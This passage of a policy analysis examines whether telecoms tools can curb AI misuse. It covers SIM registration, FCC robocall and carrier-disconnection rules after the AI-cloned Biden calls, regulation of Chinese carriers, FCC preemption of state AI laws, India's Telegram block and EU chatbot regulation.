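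The worked example suggests that the strict rule on AI accounts has small benefits to weigh against these harms. The rule would add only $24 a month to the gang's costs, but every honest user would have to register. The case for registration is stronger for messaging accounts, because fraudsters need many of them and use them to contact victims directly.

### Prices, bans and case files

The COTSI data could provide an early test of SIM binding. If India enforces its rule after 31 December, researchers could compare the price of a working WhatsApp account on an Indian number with prices in Indonesia or Bangladesh, before and after enforcement. A jump from, say, $1 to $10 in India alone would suggest that binding had disrupted the sellers. Researchers would need to allow for Indian state elections, because prices can also reflect demand. Over the 30 days before national elections, prices rose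 by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts.

After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers suspended codes from Russian numbers as of September 2025, according to the University of Cambridge. They continued to sell codes from other countries, so the ban did not end the trade.

The Indian government could publish a more direct figure from its case files. For a random sample of digital arrest scams, investigators and WhatsApp could establish whether the account's SIM card was in the phone when the fraudster called. SIM binding could disrupt many of these scams if the card was missing in 70% of cases, but even perfect compliance would leave most of them unaffected if it was missing in 10%.

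OpenAI and Anthropic hold the best evidence on whether SIM registration curbs AI misuse. OpenAI stopped requiring phone numbers for ChatGPT, so it could report whether it then banned a larger share of accounts for fraud or sexual deepfakes, allowing for changes in its models and detection. Anthropic could report what share of its banned accounts used numbers from countries with strict SIM registration, and what share of all its accounts did. Police forces could report how often a SIM register led them to a suspect in an AI-related case whom they had not already identified by other means. If this almost never happens, registration does very little to curb AI misuse, however complete the register is.

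## Can carriers stop AI-made calls and cut off distrusted networks?

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received calls from what sounded like President Biden. The voice told them to save their vote for November, implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting then. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who later said he wanted to show how dangerous the technology was, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

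Investigators took about two weeks to follow carriers' records back to a calling company in Texas. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for faking the number, so he would have faced the same fine if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had put the calls on the network and vouched for the number, settled for $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025.

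On 8 February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before using one, and recipients of illegal calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, judges in those lawsuits no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act.

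The ruling did not ban AI voices. Political campaigns, for example, can make a few artificial-voice calls a month to a home landline without consent. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

Carriers can't enforce the ruling by listening to calls, so the FCC relies on them to check who is calling and to refuse calls from companies it has disconnected. The FCC can cut off a carrier within days once it has built a case, but building one can take months. There is little sign that scam losses have fallen. The same method would be much less effective against an AI service, because internet traffic can take another route.

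### How a call gets its signature

American carriers authenticate calls with two technical standards, STIR/SHAKEN. The provider that puts a call on an internet-based phone network attaches a signed record containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade of A, B or C. The recipient's provider checks the signature with a public key, and can consider the grade when deciding whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

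| Grade | What the signing provider vouches for | Typical case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number | A bank calling from its own number through its own phone company |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the number is theirs | An office that got its numbers from a different company |
| C | Only where the call entered its network | A call from abroad arriving through an American gateway |

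To sign calls, a provider needs a digital certificate from one of 11 approved issuers, and to get one it needs a token from the system's administrator. Certificates expire, so a provider that lost its token would soon be unable to sign. The FCC's notice of proposals on upstream carriers, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), would strengthen the industry body that decides who may hold a token.

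The system works only on internet-based networks, so if a carrier in the middle of the route uses older switching equipment, the signature is lost and the next carrier receives an unsigned call. The FCC has proposed making that next carrier sign the call, but a carrier that has never dealt with the caller could honestly give only a C.

Providers also give A grades too freely. TransUnion, which sells caller-identification services, told the FCC that 89.4% of calls from the ten most prolific sources of robocalls carried an A. Some of those grades may have been accurate, because a fraudster can rent a real American number, pass the phone company's checks and then claim to be calling from a bank. Lingo's A on the Biden calls was wrong because the number belonged to somebody else. The FCC now requires providers to choose the grade themselves and sign calls with their own certificate, even if they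 hire another company to do the technical work.

### Disconnecting a carrier

The FCC's strongest sanction is removing a company from the Robocall Mitigation Database, which opened in April 2021, because other American carriers must then refuse that company's calls. The FCC can do this without the offender's cooperation or money, whereas fines are much harder to enforce. The Wall Street Journal found in 2019 that the FCC had fined robocallers $208 million since 2015 and collected $6,790.

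Removing a carrier can still be slow. The FCC notified the carrier Belthrough of suspected illegal traffic in September 2025, issued an initial decision in February 2026 and removed it in March. Throughout that time, Belthrough kept transmitting suspected illegal calls, including some from people posing as internet providers and financial institutions, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026).

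Suppose a carrier passes on a million illegal calls a day and makes a tenth of a cent on each, or $1,000 a day. If the FCC takes six months to remove it, the carrier earns about $180,000. If the owner can then set up and list a new company for $2,000, the new company would earn that back in two days, so quicker removal alone would not deter the owner. But if all other carriers refused the new company's traffic for its first two months, the owner would lose $60,000 in income, 30 times the cost of starting again.

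The FCC has made entry a little harder. A rule published in January 2026 set a $100 fee for each initial and annual filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, a $1,000 base fine for failing to update information and a $10,000 base fine for false information, according to Orrick's *FCC finalizes rule strengthening Robocall Mitigation Database filing requirements* (2026). The fee is trivial for a fraudulent carrier, and the fines matter only if the FCC can find the owner. The database grew slightly between April and July 2026, but its size doesn't show whether any of the new registrants were previous offenders.

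Disconnection looks more promising if a few companies carry most of the illegal traffic. ZipDX, a conference-call company whose chief executive campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that 45 carriers accounted for 90% of the problem calls it had analysed. Those 45 are about 0.4% of the companies in the database. ZipDX's sample may not represent all calls, but if it is even roughly representative, the FCC and the other carriers have a manageable number of companies to cut off.

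Other carriers often keep doing business with a company after learning that it is a source of scam calls. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, told the FCC that investigators repeatedly traced scam calls to SK Teleco and notified the carriers passing them on. Those carriers kept accepting its calls. Numeracle, which sells caller-verification services, blames the way carriers earn money, since they charge by traffic volume and gain nothing from the calls being legitimate.

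### The FCC's proposals on customers and upstream carriers

On 30 April 2026 the FCC's commissioners voted unanimously to propose that originating carriers check their customers more strictly. According to CyberScoop, the options include verifying a customer's name, address, government ID and alternative phone number before turning on service. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said that some carriers "do the bare minimum". The current rule requires only "effective measures" to stop customers making illegal calls, which leaves each carrier to decide what is effective.

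The FCC also asked whether to protect carriers from penalties if they use effective AI or other automated tools to screen customers and stop illegal calls, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026). Such a safe harbour would encourage carriers to invest in screening. But a carrier could buy a weak tool mainly for the legal protection, so the FCC would have to define "effective" by results, such as how many illegal calls still get through.

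On 20 May the FCC proposed rules on upstream carriers, meaning the companies that hand calls to the next carrier along. A carrier would have to:

1. collect detailed information from the upstream company;
2. review whether that company complies with the FCC's rules;
3. verify the information;
4. monitor the company's traffic;
5. refuse or end service if the company is, or is likely to be, a source of illegal calls.

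A carrier would make these checks before signing or renewing a contract, and again whenever it learned of evidence against the other company. The FCC thinks they can be stricter than checks on customers because there are far fewer carriers. The database lists about 11,000 companies, while there are 471 million retail phone connections. The upstream proposal would deal better with the invented carrier above, because other carriers would have to examine a renamed company before it could return, which could delay it.

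The proposed upstream rules would take effect at least 12 months after the FCC publishes the final version, and carriers would then have another six months to check the companies they already deal with. If the FCC published final rules in January 2027, those checks would be due in mid-2028 at the earliest. In its July notice on the database, the FCC still treated both sets of rules as proposals.

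The FCC has moved faster on phone numbers. On 19 November 2026 it adopted rules requiring internet-calling companies to make national security certifications before they can get American numbers directly. The rules cover existing holders as well as new applicants, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

### Do the figures show an effect?

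US measures of phone abuse moved in different directions after carriers began signing calls in 2021. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates the number of robocalls. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects complaints and reports of losses.

| United States | 2021 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robocalls, legal and illegal (YouMail) | 50.5 billion | 52.8 billion |
| Robocall complaints to the FTC, year to September | 3.4 million | 1.1 million |
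| Reported losses to fraud that began with a phone call (FTC) | $692 million | $948 million |

Complaints fell by about two-thirds, the best evidence in the FCC's favour. But the number of robocalls hardly changed, and reported losses rose by 37%, or about 18% after inflation. People may complain less because their phones now silence or label suspicious calls, which would be a benefit of signing. They may also have given up. Rising losses alongside fewer complaints would fit a shift from mass calling to fewer, better-aimed scams. However, many victims never report a loss, and the totals can't show what would have happened without the rules.

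These years also come before the FCC's first mass removal, in August 2025, so they can't show whether disconnection works. The number of removals is a poor guide because the FCC has removed companies in bulk for deficient paperwork, whether or not they carried scam calls. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that 49 attorneys general sent the FCC suggestions for strengthening the database in November 2026, and puts illegal robocalls at billions a month.

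### Can the rules tell AI calls from others?

None of these figures separates AI voices from recordings or human callers, and neither does the signature, which covers the number and the provider. In a footnote to its notice on upstream carriers, the FCC called its rules on artificial voices "not relevant to the discussion here".

Anti-fraud rules mostly don't need to identify AI, and neither does SIM binding. A carrier can trace an illegal call and drop the customer without knowing how the voice was made or listening to anyone's conversation.

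The consent rule is different, because a live human caller often doesn't need the consent that an artificial voice does. So someone has to establish that the voice was synthetic, usually after a complaint, from a recording or the caller's records. It is less clear how the rule applies to a person who speaks live through software that makes them sound like someone else.

AI could also weaken the FCC's approach by changing the pattern of calls. Carriers look for signs such as thousands of short calls from one customer. A fraudster with a conversational AI agent could instead make a few hundred ten-minute calls a day, spread over several carriers, and look like a small business. The current rule on upstream carriers covers only "a high volume of illegal traffic". The FCC has proposed extending it to all illegal calls, according to National Law Review's *FCC’s KYUP FNPRM Signals a Further Shift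 Toward Prescriptive Robocall Compliance Obligations* (2026). That would close the legal gap, but carriers would still struggle to spot a single call that uses a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild asking for bail money.

### Interconnection as a weapon between states

The FCC is also using its control over connections against Chinese state-owned carriers. It refused China Mobile a licence for international service in 2019, then revoked the authority of China Telecom's American subsidiary in 2021 and China Unicom's in 2022. It found, among other things, that China Telecom's network had misrouted large amounts of traffic, often for months, and that some of it was US government traffic. Courts upheld the revocations.

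Those orders did not reach every affiliate of the companies, and the FCC's licensing power generally covers traditional telecoms services, not internet-based ones. The FCC's April 2026 proposal would close some of these gaps by excluding every company on its Covered List of security threats from the automatic permission that most domestic carriers have. The FCC also asked whether to bar American carriers from connecting with those companies. *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026) compares such a ban to removal from the robocall database.

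American law normally requires carriers to connect with one another. The FCC says this duty doesn't cover connecting with a company that lacks permission to operate, because such a company isn't a "telecommunications carrier" for that purpose. It also says that connecting with one would be an "unreasonable practice".

The FCC was more tentative about data centres and points of presence, the sites where networks keep equipment and link up with each other. It only asked whether to ban connections to sites that listed companies own or operate, and whether to exempt particular sites. It also asked which carriers connect with the listed companies and what it would cost them to stop, so it did not yet know how much traffic a ban would affect.

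China Unicom's American subsidiary objected that Chinese carriers are the main gateways for traffic between China and the United States, and that a blanket ban would "fundamentally fracture a critical segment of the global communications network". It said the ban would also hurt American companies with business and supply chains in China. An American telecoms trade group also objected, according to *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

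The point about gateways is hard to dismiss, even though China Unicom obviously wants to keep its connections. Three state-owned companies dominate China's international links, so an American firm's traffic to its Shanghai office will probably pass through one of them. If the FCC banned direct links in the US, the traffic could go through Tokyo or Singapore, which would cost more and take longer. It would still reach a Chinese carrier, but outside the FCC's jurisdiction.

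By late October the FCC had not decided on the interconnection ban or on whether to stop the companies from running data centres in the US, according to AsiaOne's *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (2026). The November rules were a smaller step. They end direct access to phone numbers for China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which is cheaper for internet-calling companies than getting numbers through another carrier.

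The FCC said the November order was meant to keep numbers from "bad actors" behind illegal robocalls. China's commerce ministry called it "malicious", said it had no factual basis and warned of "necessary measures", according to The Straits Times' *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom firms’ phone number access* (2026). The order came in the same week as a summit at which President Xi had praised "stable and improved" ties with Washington. A tool built against phone fraud had become part of a dispute between governments, so it is harder for outsiders to judge whether a particular disconnection has anything to do with fraud.

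### Could the same tool isolate an AI data centre?

A regulator could cut off a data centre in its own country, because every cable out of the building leads to a carrier or internet exchange that operates under the country's laws. If they all disconnected, the AI service inside would go offline. But a government that can do this can usually also fine the company, get a court order or send the police, and these measures can target the AI service without cutting off the building's other tenants.

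The FCC's idea targets infrastructure according to who owns it. A Chinese AI company that rented servers from an American cloud provider would be unaffected, while an American start-up with a rack in a China Telecom data centre in California could lose its connection even if it had nothing to do with AI. To restrict a chatbot directly, the government would have to put its provider on the Covered List. National security agencies and other executive bodies decide what goes on the list, and the FCC only adds the names. They have listed software before, including the products of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2022, but a listing could be challenged over whether a chatbot is a "communications service".

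A foreign data centre is much harder to isolate. A phone call to an American number has to reach the American carrier that serves that number, so the carrier can stop the call by refusing it, but internet traffic can go through any network that will carry it. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the American companies Cogent and Lumen, which run two of the world's largest internet backbones, cut off their Russian customers. Russian carriers lost capacity but moved traffic to other foreign networks, and Russia stayed connected.

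An AI provider can also move more easily than a national carrier. It can rent servers in a third country or put a content delivery network in front of its machines. If it has released its model's weights, as China's DeepSeek has, American companies can host the model themselves. To keep Americans from using a chatbot run in China, the government would have to make internet providers block the service itself, which has all the problems of network blocking.

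Interconnection rules have more effect on AI agents that make phone calls. An agent needs a number and a carrier to place a call, whichever country the model runs in. If the FCC's reading of its rules holds and the dialling platforms that supply the number and carrier count as voice providers, the FCC can, without involving the model's developer, disconnect a platform that lets its customers run scams.

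### Tracing calls, before and after

The FCC could test whether removing carriers reduces scam calls by studying the 14 companies it removed in September 2026. The industry group that traces suspicious calls could check whether the scams those companies had carried reappeared within three months, and which carriers they came through. If most returned through companies with the same owners or addresses, removal did little more than make the owners use new company names. If most disappeared, or reached far fewer people, the FCC would have good grounds to remove carriers faster. Comparing the results with similar carriers the FCC had not yet removed would help separate the effect of removal from ordinary swings in scam traffic.

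To measure the share of calls made with AI, researchers need calls that nobody has filtered. A team at North Carolina State University monitored more than 66,000 unused phone lines for 11 months in 2019 and 2020 and recorded a sample of the calls. A similar project today could estimate each month how many calls used a synthetic voice, how many of those had an A-level attestation, and which carriers they came through. It would miss targeted scams, since a fraudster who clones someone's voice calls that person's family, not random numbers. For those, the police and banks would have to record whether the victim heard a familiar voice, and check the call's signature before the carriers delete their records.

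If the FCC adopts the interconnection ban, engineers could compare the routes between American and Chinese networks before and after it takes effect, and test whether chatbots hosted in China still work for American users. If they do, with a slight delay, the ban might protect American traffic from misrouting, but it would not control which AI services Americans can use.

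## Does telecoms law cover AI services at all?

Telecoms law mostly doesn't cover AI services. In Europe and the United States, it applies to companies that carry other people's messages, while a chatbot, like a website, is something people reach over the network. A government can still order internet providers to block a chatbot, because telecoms law covers the providers. But the order needs a legal basis, and governments have usually found it in laws on online content. India has done the most to stretch telecoms rules to cover apps. In the United States, the FCC asked in 2025 whether it could use telecoms law to override the states' AI laws, but left the idea out of its next set of proposals.

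### Skype, Gmail and the line between them

In two June 2019 cases, the EU Court of Justice ruled on whether internet services counted as telecoms services. In each case, a national telecoms regulator wanted an internet company to register as a telecoms provider. EU law at the time treated a service as an "electronic communications service" if it consisted wholly or mainly of conveying signals over networks.

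Belgium's regulator had fined Skype €223,454 for not registering SkypeOut, a paid feature for ringing ordinary phone numbers from a computer. Skype argued that it only supplied software and that phone companies carried the calls. The court ruled against it on 5 June because Skype had contracts with those companies, paid them to deliver the calls and charged its users for the calls, which made it responsible to the users for getting them through. Skype's terms of service denied this responsibility, but the court disregarded that.

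Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had told Google in 2012 to register Gmail. Google won on 13 June. Its servers broke emails into packets and put them on the internet, but the users' internet providers and other network operators carried them. The court held that taking part in sending a message does not by itself make a company a telecoms provider.

A chatbot is easier to place outside telecoms law than Gmail. The prompt travels over a connection that the user buys from someone else, and the AI company's own machines write the reply, so a chatbot, unlike Gmail, doesn't pass messages between people.

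The EU has since widened its telecoms law, though not far enough to include chatbots. Since December 2020 its telecoms code has also covered "interpersonal communications services", which let people exchange messages with a limited number of others whom they choose. Gmail and WhatsApp now come under telecoms law, with lighter duties than a phone company has. The code's preamble also counts conversations with a human on only one side, such as a customer writing to a bank, and a lawyer might argue that this includes chatbots. The argument looks weak, because the customer and the bank use somebody else's service to reach each other, whereas ChatGPT's users are talking to the service itself. ChatGPT has had group chats since late 2025, but the code excludes services in which messaging is only a minor extra.

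| Service | What the provider does | Position under EU telecoms law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home broadband | Carries all the customer's traffic | Covered |
| SkypeOut | Arranges and sells calls to phone numbers | Covered, as the court ruled in 2019 |
| Gmail, WhatsApp | Pass messages between people over the internet | Covered since December 2020, with lighter duties |
| Chatbot on a website or in an app | Answers the user | Not covered |
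| AI agent that rings phone numbers | Depends on who arranges the calls | Whoever sells the calls is probably covered, as Skype was |

AI comes closest to telecoms in the last row. A firm that sells AI callers and also arranges and bills for the calls looks a lot like Skype, and the FCC took a similar view of dialling platforms in July 2026. A company that only answers its own phone line with a chatbot is a phone company's customer. OpenAI was in that position when it opened an American number for ChatGPT in December 2024.

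### The FCC's question about state AI laws

American law makes a similar distinction. "Telecommunications" means carrying information of the user's choosing without changing it, while an "information service" lets users generate, store, transform or retrieve information. A chatbot sends back something different from what the user typed, so it falls well outside the first category. The FCC has extensive powers over telecommunications services and few over information services. At the start of 2025 a federal appeals court held that even broadband is an information service.

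The American dispute is about whether the FCC can stop states from regulating AI, a power lawyers call preemption. No one in it is asking the FCC to restrict chatbots, but the legal question is much the same, because an agency can generally override state rules only on subjects Congress has put in its charge.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the FCC, which had never claimed authority over AI, examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. The advocacy group Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* suggests the administration picked the FCC because no other federal agency had both the power to override state laws and even a vaguely relevant jurisdiction.

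The FCC raised the question on 30 September 2025 in two documents that were mainly about permits for building networks. The lawyers Bonner and Tate (2025) report in *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* that in the document on wireless networks, the FCC asked the public for "legal theories" under which it could override state and local AI rules. In the one on cables, they report, it asked whether such rules were "prohibiting or effectively prohibiting" telecoms services. That wording comes from Section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars state and local rules that prevent a company from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect, and requires the FCC to override any that do.

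#### The case for FCC authority

The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, urged the FCC to act (Crenshaw, 2025). Its filing explains that operators use AI to manage networks, find and repair faults, and answer customers, so state laws that restrict those tools could slow network construction.

That argument works for some hypothetical laws. Suppose a state required a person to approve every automated decision that affected a customer, including those made by software that reroutes traffic around a severed cable in a fraction of a second. An operator could hardly run a modern network there, so Section 253 would plausibly apply.

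Crenshaw wanted the FCC to go much further and override "sweeping" laws such as the one Colorado passed in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems. The filing cites an estimate that the law would cost the state $5.5 billion of GDP on the development side in 2030, and $7 billion in output among businesses that use AI. But these are losses across the state's whole economy, and Section 253 applies only to laws that keep someone from providing a telecoms service. A rule about software that screens job applicants doesn't prevent anyone from providing one.

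#### The case against

On 18 December 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined 23 attorneys general in opposing the FCC's inquiry into preempting state AI laws. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), they argued that AI is an information service beyond the FCC's reach, and that the FCC's question was too vague to support a rule. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* quotes their main objection, that if Section 253 covered decisions made by software, the FCC would have to be ready to regulate "the entire economy, from self-driving cars to the practice of law".

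Public Knowledge argues that AI may not even qualify as an information service. By definition, people reach an information service by means of telecommunications, but they reach chatbots over broadband, which is not legally telecommunications under the 2025 ruling. Public Knowledge also addresses the FCC's fallback, "ancillary" authority, which sometimes lets the agency regulate matters related to its main responsibilities. Courts have limited that authority to the transmission itself. When the FCC tried to require copy protection in television sets, an appeals court stopped it because the agency's power over broadcasting ended when the signal arrived. By the same reasoning, the FCC would have no authority over what a chatbot does between receiving a prompt and sending its reply.

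Lawrence Spiwak, who runs the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, is the most persuasive critic because his legal conclusion goes against the policy he favors. He wants the state laws gone because he thinks a patchwork of rules will slow the industry down. But in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?*, he considers it "highly unlikely" that the FCC would win in court, based on what happened to broadband.

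In 2018 the FCC classified broadband as an information service, which freed internet providers from net neutrality rules. It also tried to stop states from writing their own. A federal appeals court rejected that part in 2019, reasoning that the FCC had given up its power to regulate broadband and so had no authority to override the states. Later courts let California keep its net neutrality law and let New York require providers to offer poor households broadband for $15 a month. If the FCC can't stop a state from setting the price of broadband, it probably can't stop one from regulating the services people use over it, including AI.

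The best answer to Spiwak is Judge Stephen Williams's dissent in the 2019 case. Williams argued that leaving an industry alone is also a policy, and that states can undermine it just as they can undermine a set of rules. The majority's view lets an agency protect heavy regulation from the states but not light regulation. This is a fair complaint, but it does little to support the FCC's claim over AI, because Williams relied on the FCC having had the power to regulate broadband and possibly doing so again, and nobody has shown that it could ever have regulated chatbots.

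Spiwak also warns that twisting the Communications Act to cover AI could greatly expand the FCC's powers. If a court agreed that AI was close enough to telecoms for the FCC to shield it from state regulation, a later commission could cite the ruling to justify regulating AI companies itself.

#### The executive order and what followed

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would go further than the FCC's own inquiry, which was about obstacles to building networks, because the agency would be writing rules for AI developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the order can't override any state law by itself and doesn't explain how Section 253 would extend to AI.

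FCC chairman Brendan Carr announced the next day that the agency would start the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). He later told Congress, "We're open-minded on where that goes" (FedScoop).

The FCC's cable inquiry has moved on to proposed rules, which do not cover state AI laws. The rules, proposed on 25 June 2026, would presume that a state or local government had broken Section 253 if it took more than 120 days over a permit to lay cables, and would limit what it could charge (FCC (2026)). The full text, the FCC's *Build America* (2026), comes nearest to AI where it treats a cable as protected by Section 253 even if it also carries broadband and other services. That would protect the cables that carry AI traffic, but not the AI services themselves.

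Commissioner Anna Gomez voted for the proposal but doubted that the FCC could adopt it (*Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, 2026). She reads Section 253 as letting the agency strike down state or local rules one at a time, not whole categories in advance. On that reading, the FCC would have to challenge each state AI law separately and show that it kept someone from providing a telecoms service.

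The second round of comments closed on 5 November (Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026)). By then other bodies were leading the federal effort to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the year's main attempts as the president's order, a White House framework for legislation, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a milder one based on giving people notice.

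The bill furthest along in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI. One of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, wants stricter state laws to survive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a 1 December panel where a Utah legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate disagreed about how much state law Congress should override, though none of them was counting on the FCC.

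### India: phone numbers under one law, whole platforms under another

India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 defines telecommunication more broadly than American law does. It covers messages that have undergone "rearrangement, computation or other processes" on the way, whereas American law requires the message to arrive unchanged. A government lawyer could try to stretch this to cover a chatbot. However, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who took the bill through parliament, said in December 2023 that it didn't cover online apps, which remained under the Information Technology Act.

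The Department of Telecommunications still has some power over the apps through the October 2025 rules behind its SIM-binding directions. These rules cover unlicensed companies that identify their customers by phone number. The department can demand data from these companies about those numbers and tell them to stop using particular ones.

The validity of the rules is in dispute. The 2023 Act lets the government make rules to protect the security of telecoms networks and services, and an Indian ministry can't use a rule to give itself more power than the Act grants. Critics say that a food delivery app or a chatbot is neither a network nor a telecoms service, so the department has no authority over it. The department's best reply is that phone numbers belong to the telecoms system, and that misusing them harms the system wherever it happens. This is reasonable, but it only justifies rules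 about phone numbers. It might let the department make OpenAI close accounts opened with a fraudster's number, but not control what ChatGPT writes.

The government used the Information Technology Act for blocking. When it temporarily blocked Telegram in June 2026, Telegram sued, which gave the Delhi High Court the chance to decide how far that law goes. Justice Tejas Karia upheld the block on 19 June, three days after the first order and while the block was still in force.

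Section 69A of the Act lets the government block "information", and Telegram's challenge depended partly on whether a whole app counts as information. Karia saw no reason to exclude apps and platforms from the Act's broad definition (Bar and Bench's *Social media platforms can be blocked in entirety under Section 69A*). The text supports this reading, since the definition lists software and computer programs alongside text and images. A chatbot would fit the definition at least as well as Telegram does.

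Karia also found the block proportionate. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, he reasoned that people had repeatedly used Telegram for fraud connected with the medical entrance exam, and that the block was temporary and served to protect the exam. The Leaflet's *Judgment Summary* (2026) adds that he considered the app structurally prone to spreading unlawful material quickly and widely. Telegram had pointed to the hundreds of channels it had removed, but according to SCC Online this counted against the company, as a concession that helped to justify blocking the whole platform. If an AI company publishes how many abusive accounts it has closed, those figures might be used against it in the same way.

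Kabir Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, accepts that the text of the law supports the ruling but criticises it for lacking a "limiting principle". The ruling was the first reasoned Indian decision to allow a block on an entire platform, in this case one with more than 150 million Indian users. Nearly every large service carries some unlawful material, so a government could make a similar case against many of them. The block was easier to defend because it was short, and a court might examine one with no end date more closely.

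Section 69A allows blocking only on grounds of the security and sovereignty of India, relations with foreign states, public order, and incitement to serious offences related to these. Privacy, fraud and sexual abuse are not on the list, so an Indian government that wanted to block an image generator over sexual deepfakes would have to call them a threat to public order or use a different law.

### Nigeria: a block without a law

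On 14 July 2022 the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) reached the opposite result on Nigeria's Twitter ban. A Nigerian rights group, the Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project, and other Nigerians had brought the case. The court found that no law or court order authorised the suspension. It ruled that the suspension had violated the right to free expression, which includes receiving information as well as publishing it, and ordered Nigeria not to do it again.

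The operators cut off Twitter as soon as the regulator told them to, so its power over them was never in doubt. But the government had no law that allowed it to block a platform. An order against a chatbot would raise the same problem. Users would have a strong claim against such an order, because many people now use chatbots to get information they would once have looked up on a website.

The ruling came six months after the ban ended, too late to help people who had lost access to Twitter. In India, the court ruled early enough to make a difference, but it sided with the government.

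### When an EU country may block a chatbot

The EU's Open Internet Regulation requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally, but they may block or slow a service to obey a law or an order from a court or competent authority, to protect the network's security, or to deal with exceptional congestion. Telkomsel's ChatGPT-only data package would probably break the regulation if it were sold in the EU, judging by later EU court rulings on similar packages.

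The first exception is wide enough to allow large-scale blocking. In March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the broadcasting of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, including by internet providers. The power to block them came from sanctions law, and European telecoms regulators confirmed that providers could do so without breaking the open internet rules.

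A chatbot is more likely to be regulated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under that law, making it the first generative AI service to come under its strictest rules. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had passed 120 million by late 2025. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains that the delay was partly due to a dispute over classification, because lawmakers wrote the Act before chatbots became popular and it was unclear whether a chatbot could be a search engine. The Commission resolved this by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that retrieves, combines and presents information, some of it from the web.

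By January 2027 OpenAI must comply with duties that no telecoms licence would impose. It must assess whether ChatGPT spreads illegal content or harms minors, public security, or people's health, both every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must also give approved researchers access to data. But the classification fits a chatbot that searches the web better than one that only answers from its training, and its threshold leaves out smaller services, which may be worse offenders.

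The Digital Services Act also allows blocking, but with more conditions than the Indian power. A regulator has to use its other powers first, and then persuade a court that a continuing breach is causing serious harm and involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The block lasts four weeks, though the court can allow extensions. A European government could in theory block ChatGPT this way, but it couldn't act as quickly as Indonesia and Malaysia, which blocked Grok over a weekend.

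### New powers for old regulators

In 2019, Germany's telecoms regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lost its attempt to treat Gmail as a telecoms service. The German government has since chosen it as the main authority for enforcing the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems. Finland and Lithuania also gave their communications regulators leading roles. Enforcing the Act has little to do with telecoms law. The Act resembles product safety law, so an authority can demand a company's technical documents, order it to correct a dangerous system, and have the system taken off the market if it doesn't. Operator licences and blocking orders don't give regulators these powers over the product itself.

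The European Commission's AI Office, not the national regulators, supervises the large general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT. National regulators mostly deal with particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, so their powers don't amount to control over chatbots in general.

There are sensible reasons to give the work to a telecoms regulator. It already has engineers, lawyers and experience of supervising large companies, which a new agency would take years to build up. But knowing how to allocate radio spectrum is poor preparation for judging whether a medical AI system is safe. A regulator that can both examine an AI product and instruct internet providers might also turn to blocking too quickly, because it is used to ordering blocks.

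In July 2023, after the government asked how the telecoms industry should use AI, India's telecoms regulator, TRAI, answered that rules for telecoms alone made little sense because the same technology was spreading through every industry. It recommended an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, advised by a wider group of ministries, companies and researchers. The authority would sort uses of AI by risk, and uses that directly affect people would carry binding legal duties.

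TRAI's advice is more credible because it was not trying to protect its own powers. A new statute would also avoid the problem that the FCC and India's telecoms department both have, because parliament would define the authority's powers and courts could enforce those limits. But a new authority might take years to set up, while a government facing a flood of sexual deepfakes can order a block this week under a law it already has.

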